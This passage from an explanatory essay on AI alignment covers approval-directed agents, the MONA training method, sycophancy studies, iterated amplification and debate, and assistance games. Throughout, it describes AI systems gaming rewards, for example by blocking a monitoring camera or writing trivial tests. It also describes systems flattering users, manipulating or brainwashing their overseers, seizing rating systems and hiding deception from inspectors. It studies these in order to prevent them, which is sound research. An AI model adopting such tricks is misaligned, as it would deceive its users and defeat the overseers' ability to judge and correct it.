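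Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a learned model of Hugh may generalise badly. The model might predict that Hugh will approve of whatever maximises some measure of "utility" that fits his past ratings but isn't really his. Its predictions would be right in everyday cases, but in an unusual case the action with the most "utility" might be one that kills him. This resembles Krueger's argument that an imitator might shift from copying people to optimising.

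Christiano replied that such a prediction would be comically bad, and that it is easy to predict that people won't endorse their own deaths, but conceded that it is an open question whether this seems easy only because we are humans predicting humans. In a relevant story by Yudkowsky, a person can see into ten barrels but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The person finds this mistake ridiculous, but the guess was sensible given the AI's data.

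Christiano's argument is stronger on the example of death, because a language model has read enough about people to predict that they don't want their agents to kill them. The objection is harder to answer for less obvious mistakes. Arthur always takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so, like a copy tuned for reward, he seeks out the rare terrible action that the model of Hugh overrates. Ryan Carey raised a similar concern with Christiano, that actions near the good ones may well be good if they come from the range of things people do, but not if an optimiser searches outside that range.

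### Approval now and approval later

So far Arthur has only predicted ratings. An agent that instead tries to maximize Hugh's future ratings is more dangerous, because it can raise them by changing Hugh.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski explains the difference through two versions of wireheading, in which an agent takes over the source of its own reward. In the easy version, an agent that tries to maximise its predicted reward has an incentive to tamper with whatever calculates that reward. The fix is for the agent to judge plans by its current scoring rule, so that it rejects a plan to rewrite the rule because the plan scores badly. In the hard version, the score depends on what a human likes, and the agent can manipulate the human. Approval-direction applies a similar fix by having the agent judge plans by how Hugh would rate them now. A brainwashed Hugh might be delighted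 with Arthur, but the present Hugh would give the plan to brainwash him a very low rating.

Christiano illustrates this with a numerical example. One action, say flattery, raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates another, say an honest report, 0.1 higher than flattery.

| | Hugh's rating of flattery | Hugh's rating of an honest report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If Arthur flatters him | 0.7 | 0.8 |
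| If Arthur reports honestly | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that seeks the highest rating will flatter, because flattering gets 0.7 and reporting honestly gets 0.6. Arthur instead compares the ratings that the same Hugh would give the two actions. Whichever row Arthur believes he is in, the honest report gets a rating 0.1 higher.

The fix still leaves two gaps. If Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters afterwards, his predictions depend on what he expects to do himself. If he expected to seize the rating system and then reward himself for it, he would predict a high rating for seizing it, and that prediction could be self-fulfilling. The present Hugh also has to learn about a plan through some description of it, and a search through enough long, detailed plans might find one whose description would persuade him to approve it. Limiting Arthur to small actions helps with both problems, because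 a small action leaves too little room for a whole takeover or a long piece of persuasion.

### A stand-in for Hugh

Demski left open whether anyone can trust a learned model of human approval, and how an agent guided by approval could compete with one that plans ahead. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that resembles the human brain, restated both problems in 2026.

Hugh himself can't inspect every plan. A person in ordinary life considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and useful AI work might require billions or trillions of such judgments. Arthur therefore needs a learned model to predict Hugh's judgments, and its predictions will eventually differ from what Hugh would decide.

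A stand-in and the real user can disagree even if every single prediction is reasonable. Yudkowsky imagined an important remark that a person would make only about once in a hundred rounds. Suppose Maya queries one payment in a hundred, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Her most likely response to each payment is to say nothing, so a stand-in that always gives the most likely answer will never query any. But the chance that the real Maya would query at least one of 100 payments is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If her queries are what stops a slow drift into waste, the drift will continue. Consulting the real Maya at random would help little, because an agent that showed her one payment in twenty would catch one of her queries only about once in 2,000 payments. The agent would do better to track how many queries it should have had by now, and to stop and ask her when the actual number looks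 too low.

The second difficulty is that Hugh can't judge what he doesn't understand. In Byrnes's deliberately nonsensical example, an AI that is inventing nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Hugh has no idea what these are, so a faithful stand-in for him has no useful opinion either. Similarly, Maya may have no opinion on an "average clause", a term that reduces every payout if she has undervalued her house, but her agent must still decide whether to accept it.

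Byrnes doubts that Christiano's own methods for building such agents would work, but thinks the idea might still be worth rescuing, and finds a natural example of it in human pride. Suppose Alex prides himself on his honesty because he admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest, but merely considering the trick makes him uncomfortable because he imagines Hugh disapproving. Like Arthur, Alex judges a plan by Hugh's imagined reaction before acting on it.

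The analogy is encouraging because it suggests that an intelligent being can have this kind of motive and remain intelligent. It also makes the second difficulty less serious, since Hugh can approve of Alex's honesty without understanding his work. Similarly, Maya can't assess the average clause, but she can approve of an agent that explains the clause before accepting it. The first difficulty remains, because Alex is guided by his idea of Hugh, and nothing corrects that idea if Hugh would disagree. Proud people also deceive themselves. Byrnes offers the analogy as a clue to how such motives work and says that it isn't yet a plan.

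### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps that work only in combination. For example, an agent might disable a check and then exploit its absence.

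Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives early steps credit for later rewards. At each step, the two methods maximise different things:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA: reward for this step + approval of this step

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. A MONA agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

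Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about "control incentives". An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing its action at step i has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end of the task. A MONA agent has one only over the current state and that step's reward and approval, because later rewards don't appear in what it maximises.

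So a MONA agent gains nothing by disabling a check in one step to exploit its absence in a later one, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. The theorem also covers only the incentives that this training creates, and a model could have learned a tendency to use such tricks elsewhere.

In the test-writing experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) received a programming task in plain English. It first wrote ten tests for the program, and another language model scored them from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct. Nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole task. The model then wrote the program, and its score depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

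Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same right answer. If the task were to detect prime numbers, a program could pass ten tests that used only primes by always answering "yes". Farquhar and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times. The ordinary agents got higher scores in training, but the MONA agents wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both kinds received the same feedback, and nobody had to spot the trick. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the tasks to improve much.

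The camera experiment takes place on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in a second box and score again. Even if this takes 20 extra steps, the agent gains 1 point and loses only 0.2.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact figures from the data the DeepMind team had released, then tried a setup closer to real use. The original approval was calculated from an agent that already behaved properly. Heath replaced that calculation with two small learned models that estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to hacking.

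| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The 99.9% figure is a best case, because the exact approval already contained the right answer. The test-writing result is better evidence for the method, since the feedback there did not account for what went wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval in the camera game. The agent then had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors there was some planning distance at which it succeeded without hacking.

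Heath's agent didn't hack, but it mostly didn't do the task either. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The learned approval also relied on examples of hacking, and a designer who can label those has already solved part of the problem MONA is meant to avoid. The pilot study doesn't show whether a learned Hugh would be good enough.

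### What MONA leaves unsolved

The overseer must not base approval on results. In a third environment, where a model processed loan applications, hacking returned when approval came from simulating what would happen next. An agent can earn approval that depends on outcomes by setting up the outcome, even if the overseer doesn't understand how. These results suggest dropping the benefit of hindsight from Christiano's original list of aids for Hugh.

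Farquhar and colleagues think the best compromise is usually for the overseer to predict how useful a step will be if the agent carries on with the task. Approving only steps that the overseer could follow up personally would be even safer, but it would limit the agent more. A prediction market or a hired research team could foresee more than one person can, but the overseer would have to trust them not to reward a trick that only they had noticed.

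MONA also does not prevent cheating that fits into one step. In the test-writing task, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. Leaving Maya's cellar off the application also takes only one answer on a form, and her agent will learn to do it if she rates that answer by the premium alone. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to assess properly. For Maya, that might mean approving each answer on the form and not just the finished application.

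The other drawback is that the agent misses good strategies that nobody understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that expert players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. This is a real loss in Go, where the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. In most of life, a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a fault in the scoring, and a human often can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, because they expected developers to catch and fix most hacks for a while. They proposed it for much more capable agents, and for any safety property where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

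### What approval at a glance rewards

The best-studied single-step flaw is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when they need correction. The fault is in the ratings themselves, so it affects an agent that predicts Hugh's approval as well as one that tries to win it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

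The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a more candid AI. Those who got the sycophantic one were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. If Hugh rates answers this way, Arthur will tell him that he was right.

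*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people each talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

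In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one language model: an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy first, a baseline with no special instructions, and two versions instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four performed about equally well on a general test of knowledge, scoring 53% to 54%. But when a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

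Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and the baseline 4.41. For respect, they rated the objective version 3.66 and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the baseline. Participants couldn't see the accuracy scores, which came from a different task, and they may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. The experiment shows that people can approve less of an agent when it is candid, but it doesn't show that they prefer wrong answers.

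Large collections of human ratings suggest a weaker bias toward agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers from language models. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. Much of the effect came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

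The margin also depended on who was rating and how. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators from five countries, working on a dataset designed to capture diverse values, favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different conversations, but it suggests that a designer can reduce sycophancy by changing how people give their approval.

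These findings conflict less than they seem to. Many of the paired answers in the datasets agreed with the user to the same degree, so raters had little chance to reward flattery. In the experiments, the versions of the AI differed sharply, and people were judging an AI that had just discussed their own opinions or quarrels. A personal agent's user is usually in the same position as the people in the experiments.

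An agent also needs a detailed picture of Maya to predict what she would approve of, and that picture may make it more likely to echo her. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The users were synthetic and each test used a single reply, so the size of the effect in daily use is uncertain.

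Using a language model as the stand-in for Hugh doesn't remove the bias. The Meta team trained a small model on ratings from an AI judge. The model's inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the judge's instructions stressed qualities such as empathy or supportiveness than when they played those qualities down. The researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to cause trouble, so the result may not be typical.

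Sycophancy is the exception that Christiano's argument for graceful failure allowed for. Hugh notices when Arthur is lazy because the work disappoints him, but he is pleased when Arthur flatters him. If Maya's agent tells her she was wise to renew Policy A again, she has no reason to look at the other quotes.

People in these experiments gave their ratings straight after a conversation, whereas Christiano's Hugh thinks for hours. More time would probably help Hugh with factual mistakes. It is less clear that it would help as much with his opinion of his own conduct, since people can spend hours finding reasons why they were right. Farquhar and colleagues discuss another remedy, which is to show raters a simulation of what an answer would lead to before they rate it. Maya, for example, would see the flooded kitchen before she rated the compliment. But this makes approval depend on outcomes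 again, which risks bringing back the multi-step tricks that MONA prevents. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep approval independent of outcomes and make Hugh a better judge.

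## Making the approving human more capable

An agent that copies Maya is limited by what she would do, while an approval-directed agent is limited by what she can recognise as good. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes the dilemma the second limit creates. If an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow, people can either approve it and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them.

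Christiano's 2016 essay *Capability amplification* proposes making the human judge more capable. Amplification means getting better decisions out of a weak decision-maker by using it many times. In the essay's example, someone has twenty seconds to work out whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, helped by an AI that can't answer the question but can say how much of each dissolves in a litre. The person asks for both amounts, gets 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

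### One round of training

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. Suppose Maya wants to know whether to accept the average clause in her policy. One round would go like this:

1. Maya splits the question into easier ones. What would it cost to rebuild the house? How much has she insured it for? How does the clause change a payout?
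2. A separate copy of the current AI answers each sub-question.
3. Maya combines the answers. Rebuilding would cost £300,000, she has insured the house for £240,000, and the clause cuts every payout in the same proportion. A £30,000 leak would therefore pay only £24,000. She decides to raise the insured sum before accepting the clause.
4. The designer collects many such questions with their final answers, and trains a new AI to go straight from question to answer. This step is called distillation.
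5. The new AI replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

At the start, the AI answers at random and Maya has to do everything herself. It learns to copy her simplest answers, which lets her answer slightly harder questions with its help, and it then learns to copy those answers too. The gain per round can be small. The AI can still learn from ten copies of itself working together, even if they do only 10% better than one.

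The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines answers, which includes value judgments such as what risks to accept. The AI has no outside measure to learn from. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers, and that model produces the AI's training data.

### People consulting people

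If the rounds continued forever and every copy were perfect, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, Hugh, the overseer from the previous section, has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. In effect, he consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies.

The first round's AI imitates one person working alone. If each question is split into ten sub-questions, the second round's AI imitates a person with ten helpers, or 11 human-sized steps. The third round's AI imitates 111 steps, and the fourth's imitates 1,111. At five minutes a step, Maya would need about 93 hours to do the fourth round's work herself. The trained AI answers directly and may reach its answer in a completely different way.

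The infinite version is well defined only if the questions get easier as they are passed down. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody ever does any work. If questions can lead back to themselves, more than one set of answers may satisfy the definition, and some may be bad. For example, an answer might persuade everyone who reads it to repeat it. Christiano accepts that designers would have to rule out such cases deliberately.

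### Copying the assisted person or winning their approval

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two versions of the method. The new AI learns to give either the answer the assisted person gave (the imitative version) or the answer that person would rate highest (the approval-based version).

The imitative version tends towards HCH, which contains only people. If the designer can choose sensible people and control how they work, we have some reason to trust the tree. Part of the safety argument for copying still holds, because each step is something Maya would do. But nobody has watched a thousand copies of Maya work through each other's questions, and they could produce a harmful plan without any of them seeing enough of it to object. Hubinger points out that training reaches HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor with infinite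 data.

The approval-based version tends towards a different tree, in which people alternate with models, each trying to win an assisted person's approval. This version may be more capable because the models might offer ideas that no human would have had, but they might also offer ideas that merely sound convincing. If bad ideas take years to fail, the system will look better than it is. Christiano's argument that a careless overseer gets mediocre work rather than disaster still applies, but only if, with AI help, Maya gets better at spotting tricks faster than the agent gets better at playing them. Approval of single answers at least fits with training like MONA, which removes the incentive for multi-step tricks.

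Hubinger mentions a variant in which the person rates the AI's answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it. This makes HCH the limit again, but it loses the ideas no human would have had.

In the imitative version, Hubinger would also have the assisted person inspect each new AI for deception. The inspector has help from the latest AI, and so is at least as capable as anything the new one was trained to imitate. But the new AI could become stronger than what it imitates, or be better at hiding deception than the inspector is at finding it.

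### Errors in a large tree

Every step in the tree can go wrong. Suppose each of the 1,111 steps fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the final answer. Then

chance that the whole succeeds = 0.99¹¹¹¹ ≈ 1 in 70,000

For the whole to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 110,000 attempts.

This is too pessimistic for many questions, because people notice some bad answers. If an AI tells Maya that her house would cost £3 to rebuild, she will ask again. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the program that split the questions made a simple check of this kind. It returned a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive.

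For less obvious errors, Christiano proposes using three copies at each step. They discuss the question, each suggests an answer, and they vote on which suggestions are acceptable. If two sound copies can always outvote a bad one, a step fails only when at least two of the three fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

All 1,111 steps then succeed about 72% of the time. With five copies, the figure is about 99%.

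The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which is unlikely for copies of one model. If the model always misreads a certain clause, all five will misread it. The sound copies must also be able to agree. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies can't tell good answers from bad ones, no vote will get the failure rate below 1%. And if the bad copy is much cleverer than the others, it may persuade them.

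Random mistakes matter less in the approval-based version. If an overseer rates wrongly 1% of the time, an action's average rating shifts by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a well-trained agent should still avoid very bad actions. Consistent mistakes remain a problem because an agent can learn to exploit them.

### Tasks that may not split

*Capability amplification* gives a hard case. Suppose the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each person in the tree has one day and has never studied calculus. Nobody may be able to learn relativity in that time. The understanding would then have to be spread over many people, and they would have to write sentences that explain the theory correctly even though no single one of them understood it. Christiano calls this a hard problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

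Christiano and colleagues are optimistic about ordinary complex tasks, such as comparing two designs for a transit system. One copy of an AI can estimate costs, another can work out which passengers each design serves badly, and a person can weigh the results. They point out that organisations often do much better than individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests. Copies of an AI trained only to answer the question shouldn't have these problems, and they can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel.

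John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, thinks this misdiagnoses why organisations fail. In Wentworth's experience, most people in bureaucracies are honestly trying to help, but the work still goes badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to divide a problem in the right places. Ought, a research non-profit, tested a related idea by having people solve programming puzzles in a relay, where each person worked for about five minutes and passed on written notes. According to a participant Wentworth spoke to, the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in five minutes. This is evidence against relays, but it is weaker evidence about trees, and a puzzle that one person can solve in five minutes was a poor candidate for splitting.

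Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods would work, and *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* gives part of his reason. A language model can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks it can't imitate how the person changes over that month, at least not well enough to imitate someone spending years building a new field. A person's brain changes as he learns, but the model's parameters are fixed once its training ends. Critics replied that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them. Byrnes answered that notes on linear algebra are no use to a reader who has never learned the subject.

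This is close to the problem with the relativity textbook, since nobody in a tree of one-day Joes spends twenty years becoming an expert. Iterated amplification partly addresses this by changing the AI's parameters in every round, so the AI could accumulate understanding that no single Joe has. But the AI learns only from what assisted Joes produce, so the Joes must be able to use a new idea before the AI can learn it. Byrnes is arguing about imitation and doesn't claim that language models can't become superintelligent by other means.

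### Copies of copies

Even if a task splits well, errors can pass from one AI to the next, because each round trains an AI on the output of people who relied on the previous one. The new AI is usually slightly less accurate than the assisted person it imitates, and the next assisted person builds on its answers. A copying agent's early errors affect its own later steps in a similar way.

*ReSAIL* (2026) suggests how this can go wrong. In the methods it studies, a model with extra information teaches a version of itself that works without that information, and the updated model becomes the next teacher. With two existing methods, performance could collapse over successive cycles, and the teachers got worse too, even though the tasks and the extra information stayed the same. With a modified method, performance kept improving for the three cycles tested.

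No human took part in those cycles. In iterated amplification, a person takes part in each round and might notice the decline. That safeguard weakens when a model that predicts what the person would do takes over most of their work.

### Whether the tree still wants what the person wants

A tree of people who each have only a day to work may not have time to find out what anybody values. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano accepts that this might take long reflection or even neuroscience, but says an agent can be very useful with only a basic grasp of human preferences, as long as it stays under human control and learns the rest later. Until then, it would have to be especially cautious, or it might do something terrible without knowing that people minded.

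Wentworth raises a different problem. Suppose someone deep in the tree ignores their question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next person passes it up. In a very large tree, many such messages compete, and the ones that people feel most compelled to pass on reach the top, whether or not they are true. This may happen even when everyone involved means well. Having better-informed people in the tree and checking claims against the world would help, but a larger tree also produces more of these messages.

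### Experiments on assisted judgment

The 2018 experiments used five artificial tasks and no people. In one, the AI was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to say where an item would end up after many shuffles. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, the program standing in for the human asked where it would be after 10, then where an item in that position would be after 10 more. The AI learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computing per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, depending on the task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

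Recent experiments mostly test the narrower question of whether AI help lets a person or a weaker model judge a stronger model. A common method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Like amplification, debate uses AI to break a hard judgment into smaller ones, but each debater is trying to win.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, and many more with language models as judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. A judge chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. In a "consultancy", a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half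 the time, and the judge could question that copy.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, but 57.6% accuracy is low for someone supervising an AI, since guessing would have been right half the time. When the researchers asked about a related statement after the debate, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and so was Claude Sonnet 4's decline. Most of the other settings with weaker language models showed no comparable gain.

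The single-adviser result is the most relevant to Maya, who normally hears from one agent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that earlier experiments also found judges less accurate with one adviser than with a debate, and that many human errors arose because the adviser obscured the evidence. An honest agent would do better than an adviser who has to defend a falsehood half the time. But Maya needs protection mainly when her agent is wrong, and asking the adviser more questions gave little protection in these tests.

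Carro and colleagues also studied groups of judges. In panels of similar judges who discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. This is a reason to have different models check each step, rather than three copies of one model.

Debate can also supply the ratings that train an AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weak judge rates answers more reliably with debate than with a single adviser or the answer alone and, according to its title, debate helps. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and an AI judge decides. According to Carro and colleagues, this kind of training produces less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's ratings.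 They also cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training improved answers to mathematical problems but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

The advantage seems to shrink as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes tests from 2025 in four games, including the party game Mafia and a contest over backdoors hidden in code. Debate did best at a given gap in skill between overseer and AI, but every method failed more often as the AI grew stronger. Amplification is supposed to avoid this by strengthening the overseer in every round, but these tests don't show whether it can do so fast enough.

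### Whether the assisted principal is still the principal

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was more accurate overall than a typical human rater. The researchers therefore looked for ways to combine the two, and tested ten kinds of AI assistance for humans on cases assigned to them based on the AI's confidence. If Maya's agent is better than she is at reading policies, a similar division would leave her a small part of the work. That is reasonable for questions such as the cost of rebuilding a house, but less so for how much she would mind losing it, which the agent can't look up.

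A tree can hide that difference. Of 1,111 steps, Maya might do only the top one, while a model that predicts her does the other 1,110. Some of those steps will involve value judgments, such as when a copy of her decides that a small risk isn't worth mentioning. The digital twins in the Columbia study were closer to a generic person than to the individual they imitated. A tree built from such copies could give a carefully reasoned answer about what an average homeowner should do, and adding more copies to the vote wouldn't bring that answer closer to Maya's own.

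Wentworth's example of a business owner and a lawyer shows that this problem is older than AI. The lawyer knows the law and the owner knows what the business needs, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law would. The owner is still the client, and can ask what a clause does, refuse to sign, or find another lawyer. Maya's agent could put her in the same position by sending her the value questions and showing her which sub-answers changed the result.

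That won't cover every case. Christiano told the podcaster Daniel Filan that if a world with AI and a world without it disagreed about what is good, he wouldn't know which to trust. Maya's agent could face a smaller version of this problem if the assisted Maya, after 1,111 steps, approves Policy C, while the Maya who reads the summary at breakfast still wants Policy A. An approval-directed agent needs a rule, set beforehand, for which of them is its principal.

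## Agents that infer what their user wants

An assisting agent does not have to resolve the disagreement between the two Mayas. What she approves after 1,111 steps and what she wants at breakfast are both evidence of what matters to her, which the agent has to infer and act on. It can therefore do things that Maya would never do herself or recognise as good. It can also conclude that she is mistaken, and much of the theory of assistance is about what the agent should do in that case.

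### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that does well on a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with a robot that learns a person's reward function and then follows it. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn to seek coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of getting the person what they want. The second problem is harder. The method assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, and acting that way is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the heat.

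Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game for two players. Later papers mostly call it an assistance game. It has five rules:

1. A human and a robot act in the same world, and each sees what the other does.
2. A reward function scores what happens. Part of it, written θ, stands for what the human wants.
3. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each value that θ might have.
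4. Both players receive the same reward, which is the human's.
5. θ never changes.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest possible expected reward. It can include the robot asking questions and the human teaching, even though no rule requires either, because both players get more reward once the robot knows θ.

In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, then the robot alone makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

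| The human makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would do better to make two staples. But from that choice the robot would learn that the human prefers staples, but not how slight the preference is, so it would make only staples. By choosing differently, the human gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen goals, robots also learned more from this kind of teaching than from expert demonstrations.

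A copying agent would ignore the distinction and reproduce whatever the human did, including the teaching. If Maya read every clause of her policy aloud so that her agent could learn which ones she cares about, a copying agent would learn to read clauses aloud. An assisting agent infers what she wants from her behaviour and then does something different, often something she couldn't do. In the example, the robot makes at least 90 items, while the human can make only two.

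### Helping to build houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals, because the assistant has to plan while unsure of the goal and the computation grows quickly. Laidlaw and colleagues moved to a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, in which an assistant helps a human build a house in Minecraft. The human can see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant can't. Both players gain 1 point for each block that either correctly places or removes, and lose 1 point for each mistake.

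PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. An assistant that doesn't know the plan gets most blocks wrong at first, so PPO soon learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the human's next moves and the rewards that different actions would bring. A search through possible futures, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, then uses those predictions to choose an action.

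They tested the assistants on new houses with a simulated human:

| | Share of house completed | Blocks placed or removed by the human | Share of house built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero also did much better than an assistant trained by imitation, both with a simulated human and with real people. That assistant was trained much as companies first train language models, with general pretraining followed by fine-tuning on examples. People working with AssistanceZero needed fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated it considerably more helpful than the imitation-trained assistant and nearly as helpful as a human expert.

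This is the most direct evidence that assistance can beat imitation, though a building game is an easy case for it. The human knows exactly which house they want and doesn't change their mind, and every block is either right or wrong. Maya has no such plan for her insurance. The experiment does show that an agent can do the computation that assistance requires when there are very many possible goals, which researchers had doubted.

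Assistance also relies partly on imitation. To learn from Maya's behaviour, the agent needs a model of what she would do if she wanted one thing or another. Laidlaw and colleagues' most helpful assistants used a human model that combined imitation of people with planning. An assistant can therefore share the faults of digital twins. If it models Maya as more rational than she is, it will assume that she compared the quotes every year and still chose Policy A, and will mistake her inattention for loyalty.

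### Why an uncertain agent leaves its off switch alone

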